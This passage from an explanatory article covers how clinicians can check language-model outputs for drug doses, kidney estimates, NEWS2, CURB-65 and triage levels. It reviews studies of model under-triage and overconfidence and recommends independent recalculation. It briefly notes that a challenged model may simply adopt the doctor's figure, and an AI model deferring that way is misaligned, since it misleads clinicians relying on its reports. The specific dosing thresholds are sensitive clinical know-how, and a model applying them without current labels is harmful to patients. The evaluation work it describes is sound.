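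For the man in the example, however, the change would raise the estimate from 48.5 to 68 and the rivaroxaban dose from 15 mg to 20 mg. Even if eGFR measures kidney function better, that does not show that the higher dose is safe for patients like him. Until a manufacturer or regulator revises the cutoff, the estimate specified on the label is the safer choice for these anticoagulants. A model may have learned from both the labels and the newer advice, so a doctor who asks only for "kidney function" could get either estimate.

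### The vancomycin case

In one published example, a model stated the right equation but got the wrong result. In *Assessing the accuracy and quality of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot-generated responses*, Shiferaw, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put 18 questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two researchers each entered every question on separate computers, and five investigators graded the 36 answers from 0 to 3. One question asked how to manage vancomycin, an antibiotic that the kidneys remove, in a 61-year-old man who weighed 150 lb and had a creatinine of 2.3.

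In one of the two answers, ChatGPT wrote out the Cockcroft-Gault equation and gave a clearance of 36.3 mL/min. When the investigators entered the same numbers into a calculator, they got 32.6 (the exact result is closer to 32.5). ChatGPT had converted the weight to 68.18 kg instead of 68.04, a difference of only 0.2%. The rest of the error, about 12%, came from the arithmetic.

The error might not have harmed this patient. For serious infections with resistant staphylococci, US guidelines recommend a total vancomycin exposure of 400 to 600 mg·h/L over 24 hours. If the drug's clearance is proportional to creatinine clearance, a dose meant to give 500 would give 500 × 36.3 ÷ 32.5 = 558, which is still in range. A dose meant to give 550 would give 614, which is slightly too high. Hospitals also measure vancomycin levels and adjust the dose, so they could still correct the mistake, whereas patients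 taking rivaroxaban rarely have their levels measured.

Shiferaw and colleagues also criticized ChatGPT for assuming that the creatinine was in mg/dL. That assumption was reasonable, because a creatinine of 2.3 µmol/L would be far below that of any living adult. Asking whether the creatinine was stable would have been more useful, since people who need vancomycin are often acutely ill.

Other answers applied the wrong rule rather than getting the arithmetic wrong. ChatGPT listed the epilepsy drugs carbamazepine and phenytoin as needing lower doses in kidney disease, although they don't. It also advised on a man taking 7.5 mg of warfarin a day whose INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, was 1.7. The usual target in atrial fibrillation is 2 to 3, so he needed more warfarin. ChatGPT instead cut his weekly dose by 15%, from 52.5 mg to 44.6 mg, and correctly divided by seven to get 6.4 mg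 a day. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have caught this error.

GPT-3.5 scored 12 of a possible 36 points on questions that asked for a plan, including those on vancomycin and warfarin, compared with 27 on simple factual questions. These results are out of date because GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

### Newer studies of doses

The clinical search tool OpenEvidence is a more relevant test because doctors now use it for treatment questions. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found mistakes in the tool's dosing recommendations for a heart medication, and describes one dose as dangerously high. When asked about managing miscarriage, the tool summarized research that did not apply.

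The paper appeared in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* by mid-June, before the school publicized it in September. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post by a Wisconsin association of health librarians, describes it as a review of the literature on OpenEvidence combined with specific questions about drug therapy. The librarians highlight the errors in summarizing sources, which they think earlier research had largely overlooked. A misread source can be harder to catch than a missing one because a doctor may take a reference beside a dose as confirmation.

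The Wisconsin researchers chose the questions they put to OpenEvidence, so their findings can prove that it makes a certain kind of mistake but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The developer may also have changed the product since the test. The findings are still a sound reason to look up every dose OpenEvidence gives.

Doximity, which runs a professional network for US doctors and sells AI tools to hospitals, published dosing research in October 2026. Hughes (2026) reports in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* that the company found that general AI models made many dose errors and that its new dose verification tool outperformed them. Hughes calls the research Doximity's latest attempt to stand out as large AI companies move into healthcare.

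The company has a direct financial interest in that result. Landi (2026) reports in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* that more than 190 organizations had bought the company's AI suite by November, up from 165 a quarter earlier. The company has made clinical reliability a major part of its sales pitch and launched the dose tool, DoseCheck, to support that pitch. A company that tests its own product can choose questions that favor it, even unintentionally.

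Doximity's claim that general models sometimes give dangerous doses fits what researchers with no product to sell have found. But its claim that DoseCheck is better needs confirmation from outsiders who write their own questions and mark the answers without knowing which system produced them.

Potassium dosing shows why such questions need realistic patients. A small overdose can stop the heart, and people with poor kidney function are at particular risk because they excrete potassium slowly. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint on language models and potassium replacement, criticizes an earlier benchmark, MedAgentBench, for testing the dose with a single rule. A model could perfectly follow a rule based only on the potassium level and still be unsafe, because the rule would give the same dose to a patient with healthy kidneys and one on dialysis.

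*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested whether eight models could apply the instructions for over-the-counter medicines. Each question listed the doses a person had taken and when, and each model answered every question five times. Overall accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%. The models differed more in how often they approved a dose they should have refused, and in how well they recognized that a question lacked the information needed to answer it, than they did in accuracy. Two models with similar accuracy could therefore carry quite different risks.

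The study did not cover kidney dosing, but its experiments with prompts are relevant. When the prompt told the models to check the dose, the timing and any missing information, they approved fewer unsafe doses, though their overall accuracy sometimes fell. Supplying the drug facts made them more accurate but could also make them overlook missing information. Similarly, a chatbot may be more likely to apply the cutoff of 50 mL/min correctly if the doctor pastes in the rivaroxaban label. But if the doctor has left out the man's weight, the chatbot may use his eGFR of 69 instead of requesting the weight.

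## Triage and early-warning scores

Hospital staff use NEWS2, an early-warning score, and CURB-65, a pneumonia score, to judge how ill a patient is. Both add up points for measurements and simple findings, so anyone using the same values should get the same total, and a calculator can check it. Triage levels on the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System come from a series of questions, some of which require judgment. A calculator can't check those answers, so a clinician has to check a model's triage level another way.

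### How NEWS2 works

NEWS2 is the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to notice when a patient is getting worse. Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives at hospital with a cough and a fever. The table lists her points, based on the official chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017).

| Measurement | Her value | Range on the chart | Points |
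|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 1 | 93% | 92–93% | 2 |
| Air or oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 95 per minute | 91–110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2 °C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

*NEWS thresholds and triggers* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) sets the emergency threshold at a total NEWS2 score of 7, which calls for an urgent or emergency response from a team that includes staff with critical care skills. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent response, as does a score of 3 for any single measurement, even if the total is lower. Under the college's later *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020), a clinician should assess a hospital patient within 30 minutes of a new score of 7 or more, and within 60 minutes of a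 new score of 5 or 6.

The woman's score is exactly on the threshold, so one point less would change the response. She would score 6 if her pulse were 90 instead of 95, and 5 if a model read her breathing rate as 20 instead of 22.

### The wrong oxygen scale

Some people with long-term lung disease have chronically high carbon dioxide, and their doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of only 88% to 92%. NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for them, Scale 2, on which a saturation of 93% on air scores 0 instead of 2. If a model uses Scale 2 for the woman by mistake, her total falls from 7 to 5, even though every measurement and the addition are correct.

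The mistake doubles the recommended time limit for a clinician to assess her. English guidance also uses NEWS2 thresholds to set the timing of antibiotics, according to Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, so the mistake may delay treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Scale 2 is only for patients with a blood gas test, from this admission or an earlier one, that confirmed respiratory failure with high carbon dioxide. A competent clinician has to decide to use it and record that decision. The Royal College of Physicians acknowledged in 2020 that staff often used Scale 2 for patients who had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) but no such history. A model that finds "COPD" in the woman's record could do the same, so her doctor should look for the blood gas result and the recorded decision, and use Scale 1 unless both are there.

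Using Scale 1 for a patient who needs Scale 2 can make the score too high. A saturation of 90% on air scores 3 on Scale 1 but 0 on Scale 2. The false alarm could lead someone to give extra oxygen, which can raise the patient's carbon dioxide level further.

If staff have no thermometer, the college advises them to calculate the score without a temperature and mark it as incomplete. The woman would then score at least 6, because a missing value can add points but never subtract them. A model that assumes a normal temperature would also return 6, but without the warning that the true score may be higher. If staff have the equipment but can't get a reading, they should respond immediately.

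Before the original score was launched, its developers compared it with 33 other early-warning systems on almost 200,000 observations, and it performed well, according to the Royal College of Physicians (2017). The score is not suitable for children under 16 or during pregnancy, and it can be unreliable after a spinal cord injury, but a language model may still return a total for any of these patients.

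### CURB-65 and a second unit trap

CURB-65 estimates the risk of death in the 30 days after a diagnosis of pneumonia. It gives one point for each of the following:

- new confusion
- urea above 7 mmol/L
- a breathing rate of 30 or more
- systolic pressure below 90 mmHg or diastolic pressure of 60 or less
- age 65 or older

Suppose the woman has pneumonia, a blood pressure of 108/66 and a urea of 5.7 mmol/L. Her age gives her a score of 1. Doctors usually regard 0 or 1 as low risk and consider hospital care at 2 or above.

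American laboratories report urea nitrogen in mg/dL instead of urea in mmol/L, and her result in those units would be 16. A model that compares 16 with the cutoff of 7 gives her an extra point and moves her into the next risk group. (The cutoff in mg/dL is about 19.6.)

Her CURB-65 of 1 is consistent with her NEWS2 of 7. A breathing rate of 22 scores two points in NEWS2 and none in CURB-65, and CURB-65 doesn't include her saturation, pulse or temperature. A model could correctly report "low-risk pneumonia" but omit that she needs a clinician within half an hour.

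### Why a triage level has no calculator

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. A nurse or doctor works through four decision points:

1. Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
3. How many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, will the patient need? None means level 5 and one means level 4.
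4. If the patient needs two or more, are the vital signs in the danger zone? For an adult, that means a pulse above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or a saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse considers level 2. Otherwise the level is 3.

The woman doesn't need a life-saving intervention, but she will probably need blood tests, an X-ray and intravenous antibiotics. Her breathing rate of 22 is in the danger zone, so the nurse has to consider level 2 but doesn't have to choose it. One nurse might suspect sepsis and choose level 2, another might see her talking comfortably and choose level 3, and both would have followed the protocol.

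In the Manchester Triage System, the nurse picks one of about 50 flowcharts to match the main complaint, such as shortness of breath in adults. Each flowchart lists signs in order of urgency, and the first one the patient has determines the category, from immediate to non-urgent. The nurse can measure some signs, such as low oxygen saturation, but picking the flowchart and rating the severity of pain depend on the nurse's judgment. Software can take a nurse through the steps without skipping any, but it can't check whether the nurse's answers are right.

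### How closely models match triage staff

Under-triage means assigning a patient too low an urgency, which can delay treatment. Over-triage means assigning too high an urgency, which can take a bed or a doctor away from a sicker patient. An overall accuracy figure counts both errors together.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared seven models with the ESI levels that 25 doctors had assigned to 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus any vital signs and level of consciousness the doctors had recorded.

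| Model | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Average difference in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.467 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.304 | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.261 | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | −0.15 |

Quadratic weighted kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing level 1 with level 3 counts four times as much as confusing level 1 with level 2. (The abstract gives higher figures for Claude Sonnet 4 than the results table, which is the source of the figures above.)

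A negative average difference means that the model chose more urgent levels than the doctors on average, as all seven models did. A model can do this and still under-triage many patients. If every error had been by one level, DeepSeek's figures would mean that it rated about 31% of patients too urgent and 9% not urgent enough. For GPT-5 Instant, the figures would be about 37% and 22%. These are rough estimates because some errors were larger.

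In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 assign Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels to 10,030 emergency patients from a database of US hospital records. It matched the recorded level in 57.5% of cases, rated 13.1% as less urgent than recorded (under-triage) and rated 29.5% as more urgent (over-triage). It under-triaged 67.1% of patients at level 1, the most urgent level, almost always by one level, and 26.3% of patients with sudden neurological complaints.

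Part of this gap comes from missing information. Heerschap and colleagues were testing a tool for patients to use before reaching the hospital, so they didn't give GPT-5.2 the vital signs that the triage nurses had. All the patients were also ill enough for a hospital bed, and only 43 had a recorded level of 4 or 5. The results therefore can't show how well the model recognizes people who can safely wait.

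Models also have trouble when information arrives gradually, as it does in real triage. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read conversations between a nurse and a patient. They reached a weighted kappa of 0.592 to 0.701 when given the complete written record, but their agreement fell when they had to judge from the conversations, and more conversation didn't help. Deleting the opening exchange about the main complaint changed their answers throughout, while deleting later ones made almost no difference.

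The models could still identify warning signs in the later exchanges but didn't use them to correct the triage level. On 50 of the conversations, the models could choose when to decide, and the best one scored 0.295. Three emergency clinicians, who tended to wait for more information, scored 0.887 to 0.943. Those conversations were computer-generated from cases with a known triage level and may have been easier for clinicians to assess than real patients.

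Newer models make the same kinds of error. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) had models read completed triage conversations, also simulated from hospital records. GPT-5.6 under-triaged 37.3% of patients and Claude Fable 5 under-triaged 41.3%. These rates are much higher than in the GPT-5.2 test, but the two tests used different patients and information, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are worse. Still, with rates this high, a clinician can't count on a model to err on the side of caution.

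Staff also make triage errors. Zhu, Shi and Zhou cite a study of more than five million emergency visits that classed 32.2% of ESI levels as wrong, including 3.3% as under-triage. That study used its own definition of a wrong level, while the model studies treat the level that staff recorded as correct. The 3.3% is therefore not directly comparable with the models' rates, and some of the models' "errors" may be mistakes by the staff.

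### The ChatGPT Health study

ChatGPT Health is an OpenAI product that gives health advice to the public. In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a test of it by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The team then ran every scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 answers. The versions varied details such as the patient's race, the patient's insurance and whether a relative played down the symptoms.

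ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. It also over-triaged, correctly identifying only 35% of non-urgent cases, according to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*.

The headline figure comes from only four scenarios, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the released data, the exact rate of 51.6% was 33 misses in 64 answers. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The result is good evidence that ChatGPT Health could miss an emergency, but four scenarios can't show what share of all emergencies it misses.

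OpenAI welcomed independent research but told Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. The study's prompts did require the model to choose one of four answers, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now, and did not let it ask questions first.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the effect of format by giving the four emergency scenarios to six other models. The models under-triaged 16.7% of the time with the original prompts and 50.0% of the time when the researchers rewrote the scenarios as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely. When the models had to answer those same messages with a single letter, the rate was 20.8%.

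Every miss in the free-form answers was graded as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to be seen that day, check glucose and ketones at once, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. Whether this advice is under-triage depends partly on how a grader interprets it, and on whether the patient has a meter and follows it.

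These results support OpenAI's point that the format affects the score, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product, and ordinary messages raised the measured under-triage.

A consumer chatbot and a hospital triage nurse also do different jobs. The chatbot advises someone at home whether to seek care, usually without an examination, and if it is wrong, the person may stay home unmonitored. The nurse decides which patients already at the hospital are seen first, can take measurements, and can change a patient's level if they get worse. The 51.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would assign the wrong ESI level in a hospital.

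OpenEvidence, the search tool for clinicians, did better on the same scenarios. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that the tool under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies but over-triaged 68.0% of cases suitable for home care. It under-triaged 25% of emergencies when the scenarios lacked objective data such as vital signs or test results, and none when they included such data. A clinician who asks a model about urgency should therefore include these data.

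### What can replace recalculation

The best substitute for a calculator is a second trained assessor, who sees the patient and chooses a triage level before looking at the model's. The doctors in Thessaloniki consulted a senior emergency physician when they were unsure. A second model is a poor replacement for a human assessor because it can easily share the first model's error. Srirag and colleagues found that their models agreed more with each other than with the correct levels.

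Asking the same model again isn't a reliable check either. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases 20 times each, and GPT-5.2 gave its most common level for a case in 85% of runs on average. A second tool, which used a statistical model to set the level, gave the same level every time but under-triaged 29.8% of the 10,030 patients. A model's stated confidence is also unreliable. For most of the models that Zhu, Shi and Zhou could assess, stated confidence was at least as high when they severely under-triaged a patient as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were exceptions, with lower stated confidence when they severely under-triaged.

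If no second assessor is free, the clinician can work through the protocol's decision points and answer each one by assessing the patient. Suppose a model assigns level 3 to the woman with the cough. At the fourth decision point, the nurse will see that the woman's breathing rate is in the danger zone and will have to decide whether she should be level 2. A nurse who compared only the final levels could miss the breathing rate.

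When doubt remains, a department can have staff assume the more urgent possibility. NEWS2 already has such a rule. If staff don't know whether a patient's confusion is new, they assume it is and add 3 points, which would take the woman's score from 7 to 10. For triage levels, staff would use the more urgent of two plausible levels until someone settles the question. This increases over-triage, so staff should settle the question quickly. None of these triage studies tested whether such safeguards reduce harm.

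### Checking without delaying treatment

In an emergency, staff may wait for a check before lowering a patient's level of urgency, but they must never wait for one before raising it. If a patient can't breathe properly or doesn't respond, staff should call for help before anyone calculates a score. The Royal College of Physicians likewise advises that any concern about a patient should prompt an urgent review, whatever the NEWS2 total.

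For other patients, a few quick checks come before acting on the model's result:

1. Read the measurements from the monitor or the patient, not from the model's reply.
2. Add up the points on the official chart, using Scale 1 unless the record confirms that the patient needs Scale 2.
3. Look for any single score of 3.
4. If the totals differ, act on the higher one.

If a model gives the woman 5 and the nurse gets 7, the nurse calls the emergency team at once. If the model gives 7 and the nurse gets 5, the nurse still starts the emergency response, then repeats the measurements and steps it down only if the lower score holds. Under the guidance, a clinician should assess the patient within 30 minutes, so staff shouldn't spend that time investigating the model's mistake.

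Before giving a drug, staff also have to check for allergies and confirm the dose and its unit. Adjusting an antibiotic for kidney function can often wait until after the first dose, because poor kidney function mainly affects how quickly later doses build up. This doesn't apply to every drug, so whether the adjustment can wait depends on the drug's protocol.

Other checks can wait until treatment is under way. Staff can then search old records for a blood gas result, ask a relative whether the confusion is new, calculate CURB-65 when the urea result arrives, and work out why the two totals differed. The guidance calls for new observations every 30 minutes at first for a patient who scores 7 or more, so staff should soon notice a misread pulse or breathing rate.

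## How to check a score independently and resolve a mismatch

A recalculation catches a model's mistake only if it doesn't repeat that mistake. Suppose the 78-year-old man's record contains two weights, 72 kg in a clinic letter from two years ago and 62 kg from last week. The model uses the old weight and returns a creatinine clearance of 56.4 mL/min. His doctor copies the model's inputs into a calculator website, also gets 56.4, and prescribes 20 mg of rivaroxaban. With his current weight, his clearance is 48.5 mL/min and the right dose is 15 mg. The matching results show only that the model applied the formula correctly to the inputs it used.

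### What makes a check independent

In an independent check, the doctor reads every input from the record, takes the formula from a validated calculator and, where possible, works out the result before looking at the model's answer. The order matters because a doctor who has already seen 56.4 may stop searching at the first weight that produces it. Reading the answer critically is not enough, since physicians often fail to recognize errors in medical information from AI, according to research that Ashoo (2026) discusses in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*

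When Ye and colleagues audited the MedCalc-Bench answer key, they hid the original answer from the model that recalculated each case, and in most cases they hid both answers from the physicians who settled the disputes. A doctor has often read the model's reply already, so a reasonable compromise is to close it and write down a fresh result before reopening it. For a high-risk drug, a colleague who hasn't seen the reply can do the calculation instead.

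Asking the same model again is a poor check because it uses the same text and the same learned version of the formula. In the same conversation, that text also includes its earlier answer. A new conversation removes the earlier answer but not an error in the record, such as an outdated weight in a clinic letter. A different model may use the same wrong value, particularly if that value is easy to find in the record.

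In the MedCalc-Bench audit, one model found many errors that others had made, and the physicians' results matched its fresh answers far more often than they matched the original key. Lange's warning, quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), that clinicians who rely on AI to check AI end up "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them" is therefore too sweeping. Even so, the model disagreed with the physicians in about a quarter of the disputed cases, which is far too many for a check that nobody else reviews.

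### How many errors a check misses

A hypothetical clinic gets 100 scores from a model, and five are wrong. Three have a wrong input, and two have a wrong formula or arithmetic. The staff catch 90% of the errors that their check can reveal.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Calculator, with the model's inputs copied | 2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Calculator, with inputs read again from the record | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

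If *E* is the number of errors, *S* the number of shared errors and *c* the share of the remaining errors that staff catch, the calculation is:

missed = *S* + (1 − *c*) × (*E* − *S*)

Copying the inputs makes *S* equal to 3. More careful typing can raise *c*, but even if *c* were 100%, the check would still miss those three errors. Reading the inputs again reduces *S* to zero in this example, but *S* would rarely reach zero in a real clinic because the record can be wrong. If a nurse typed the wrong weight last week, both the model and the doctor will use it.

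The figures are made up, but the split between input errors and other errors is realistic for a model backed by good software, because more than half of the wrong answers in Zhong and colleagues' test involved a wrong input. A standalone model makes more formula and arithmetic errors, so copying its inputs into a calculator would catch a larger share of its mistakes.

Staff also make mistakes when they recalculate. If they get 2 of the 95 scores that the model got right wrong, they will see 6.5 mismatches on average, and about three in ten of those will come from their own errors. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look for the cause rather than assume that the model is wrong.

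### Checking one score

The steps below apply to a score, an estimate or a dose when there is no emergency.

1. Write down the decision, then name the calculator and version it requires. For rivaroxaban in atrial fibrillation, the US label requires the Cockcroft-Gault equation with actual weight.
2. Confirm that the calculator applies to the patient. Cockcroft-Gault, for example, needs a steady creatinine.
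3. Open a validated calculator without using a link from the model's reply, and read the definition beside each field.
4. Read each input from the record or ask the patient, and note its date and unit. If a value is missing, get it before going on.
5. Enter the values, compare what is on the screen with the record, and write down the result.
6. Open the model's answer. Compare the inputs one by one, then the results.
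7. Look up the action threshold or dose in the current guideline or drug label.
8. If the inputs, result and dose all agree, act on them. If they don't, resolve the mismatch first.

For the man in the example, the doctor needs only his age, sex, latest creatinine and latest weight. At step 6, the doctor compares his latest weight, 62 kg, with the model's 72 kg and finds that the model used an old weight.

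Reading the definitions at step 3 matters even for familiar rules. On MDCalc's blog, co-founder Joe Habboushe describes a resident who wanted to send a 65-year-old man home without a head scan after he slipped on ice and briefly lost consciousness. The resident reported that the Canadian CT Head Rule was negative, but it was positive because the rule counts an age of 65 or older as a high-risk feature. HAS-BLED gives its age point only to people older than 65, so someone who remembers the cutoff but not the exact wording, and applies it the same way in both, will score a 65-year-old incorrectly on one of them.

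Step 3 also depends on the doctor recognizing a validated calculator. MDCalc (2025) announced quality ratings for its more than 800 tools, which could help doctors choose between formulas. Software can implement a good formula incorrectly, so a department should test a calculator before relying on it. Staff can enter a few patients whose results they have worked out by hand, including some with values exactly at a cutoff. For Cockcroft-Gault, they can use the 78-year-old man, whose weight of 62 kg and creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL should give 48.5 mL/min.

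### Sorting results by risk

Few departments have time to recalculate every number a model produces, so they can choose which results to check based on what someone will do with them. The model's stated confidence is a poor reason to skip a check, and so is a score that appears far from a threshold, because both come from the answer that needs checking.

| How much to check | Kind of result | Examples |
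|---|---|---|
| Every result | It could start, stop or change treatment, or lower a patient's urgency | A rivaroxaban dose; a stroke score that decides on an anticoagulant; a NEWS2 total |
| A random sample | Nobody will treat a patient differently until someone has recalculated it | A list of patients to invite for review; an audit of old scores |
| None | Nobody will apply it to a patient | A made-up case for teaching; an explanation of how a score works |

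Doses always belong in the top row, even when the reply includes references. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy reported a dangerously high dose from OpenEvidence, which cites its sources. A pharmacist should also separately calculate children's doses, which depend on weight, and doses of drugs with a narrow safety margin, such as insulin, opioids and intravenous potassium.

A sample has to include patients the model did not flag. Suppose a practice uses an extraction pipeline to search its records for untreated patients who need an anticoagulant. A doctor will recalculate the score of everyone on the resulting list and so catch scores that are too high. But if the pipeline scored a patient 1 instead of 2, nobody will check that score unless the sample includes patients who are not on the list.

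Showing that errors are rare takes a large sample. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors among *n* randomly chosen scores is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 6%, a sample of 50 would be free of errors about 5% of the time (0.94^50 = 0.045). So 50 correct scores in a row are good evidence that the error rate is below 6%, but equally good evidence that it is below 1% would take about 300. A new version of the model or a new letter template can change the error rate, so staff have to sample again after either.

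When two separate systems calculate the same score, staff can start with the cases where the systems disagree. To make the most of their physicians' time, Ye and colleagues ranked cases by the size of the disagreement and chose 50 from that list for the physicians to recalculate. The physicians did not recalculate cases where the two answers agreed, so the study can't show how often matching answers were wrong. A department that uses this method should also check a random sample of the cases where the answers agree.

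### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When the results differ, the doctor can look for the cause in this order, which begins with the causes that are both common and quick to rule out:

1. Inputs: do both calculations use the same values, with nothing missing or added?
2. Dates: does each value come from the right visit, and is the age correct today?
3. Units: is creatinine in mg/dL or µmol/L, and weight in kilograms or pounds?
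4. Version: did both use the same formula, such as CKD-EPI 2021, and the same kind of weight?
5. Definitions: did both count the same things as, for example, hypertension or vascular disease?
6. Rounding: did either calculation round a value before the last step?

With a points score, comparing the items will usually reveal the cause of a mismatch. The Cockcroft-Gault equation multiplies and divides its factors, so the ratio of the larger result to the smaller often matches a particular mistake.

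| Larger result ÷ smaller result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| About 1.18 | Only one calculation used the factor of 0.85 for women |
| About 2.2 | One calculation treated pounds as kilograms |
| About 88 | One calculation used creatinine in the wrong unit |
| The ratio of two weights or two creatinine values in the record | The calculations used values from different dates |

For the man in the example, 56.4 ÷ 48.5 is 1.16, which equals 72 ÷ 62. But 1.16 is also close to 1.18, so the doctor still has to check which weight the model used before deciding what caused the mismatch.

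Rounding explains only small gaps. The man's creatinine is 97 µmol/L, which the laboratory might also report as 1.1 mg/dL. The µmol/L version of the equation gives 48.7 mL/min and the mg/dL version gives 48.5, and neither is wrong. But near a threshold, rounding can change the dose. Under the US label, a patient with a clearance of 50.4 mL/min gets 20 mg of rivaroxaban, but someone who rounds the result to 50 will prescribe 15 mg. It is safest to keep a decimal place until after comparing the result with the threshold.

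### Deciding what to do in the meantime

A mismatch is more urgent to explain when the two results fall on opposite sides of an action threshold. The actual results, 48.5 and 56.4 mL/min, lead to different rivaroxaban doses, so the doctor should resolve the mismatch before prescribing. If the model had returned 45 mL/min instead of 56.4, the dose would be 15 mg either way, and the doctor could prescribe it and look for the cause afterwards. The cause would still matter, because the same wrong weight could affect the next drug.

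Averaging the two results can lead to the wrong dose. The average of 48.5 and 56.4 is 52.4, which would give the man the higher dose even though his correct result calls for the lower one. Telling the model about the mismatch and asking it to reconsider doesn't settle much, because it may simply adopt the doctor's figure. It can be useful to ask which weight the model used and where in the record that weight appears, so the doctor can look up the passage.

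If the cause of the mismatch isn't obvious within a few minutes, the doctor can wait or take the safer option. Waiting is usually reasonable for a new prescription in a stable patient. If the man is about to start rivaroxaban, waiting an hour for a pharmacist adds little to his risk of stroke. If he already takes it, skipping doses could be dangerous, so he would normally continue his current dose while staff investigate, unless he is bleeding or the pharmacist advises otherwise. The lower dose isn't always safer, because too little anticoagulant can allow a clot to form. For triage and early-warning scores, the safer option is the more urgent one.

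A pharmacist is the best person to ask about a dose or a kidney estimate, and a senior clinician about a definition or a judgment, such as whether a patient's symptoms amount to heart failure. The doctor should give them the patient's details and the question but hold back both results until they have worked out their own. Otherwise the doctor is asking them to choose between two numbers that could both be wrong.

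If a wrong weight in the record caused the mismatch, staff should correct the record so that the next calculation doesn't use the same weight. They should report faults in a model or calculator to the hospital's safety team and the supplier. The report should include the exact inputs, so that the supplier can reproduce the fault, but not the patient's name. In Britain, the MHRA also accepts reports of faults in medical software.

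### When the calculator is wrong

A mismatch can also come from a fault in the calculator. QRISK2, a British calculator, estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and family doctors in England used it to decide whom to offer a statin. Many ran it inside SystmOne, a record system made by TPP. In April 2016, TPP found that the built-in version had been giving some patients the wrong score, in some cases since 2009.

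The QRISK2 formula was correct, but the software filled in its inputs incorrectly. Record systems store diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of codes. TPP explained that the tool lacked some codes and that others were mistranslated, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). The calculator could therefore miss a diagnosis that was in the record.

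*QRISK2 review process*, Geddes's letter from NHS England to family doctors, describes how doctors got scores without this error if they cleared the form and typed in the details themselves, or used the online version. This is a good reason to enter inputs by hand. If a doctor had compared a chatbot's correct QRISK2 score with the one from the pre-filled SystmOne calculator, the doctor would have seen a mismatch and probably rejected the correct score. Running that calculator again, or asking a neighboring practice with the same software to do so, would have repeated the error.

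TPP put the number of patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. It expected that only a "handful" had crossed a treatment threshold and would need to see their doctor again, and the MHRA called the risk to patients low. Pulse warned in *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* that thousands could have missed out on treatment. The two assessments could both be right, because even one such patient in each practice would make 2,600 people.

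According to Management in Practice, TPP told the national body for health data about the fault, and the MHRA heard of it on April 26 and wrote to practices on May 11. TPP disabled the calculator and directed doctors to the online version. The MHRA announced on June 9 that TPP had fixed the fault, about six weeks after first hearing of it.

NHS England then had to decide which patients doctors should review first. Its clinical directors based the order on treatment thresholds, not on the size of the error:

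1. Patients not taking a statin whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had scored below 20% but had a condition that calls for a statin anyway
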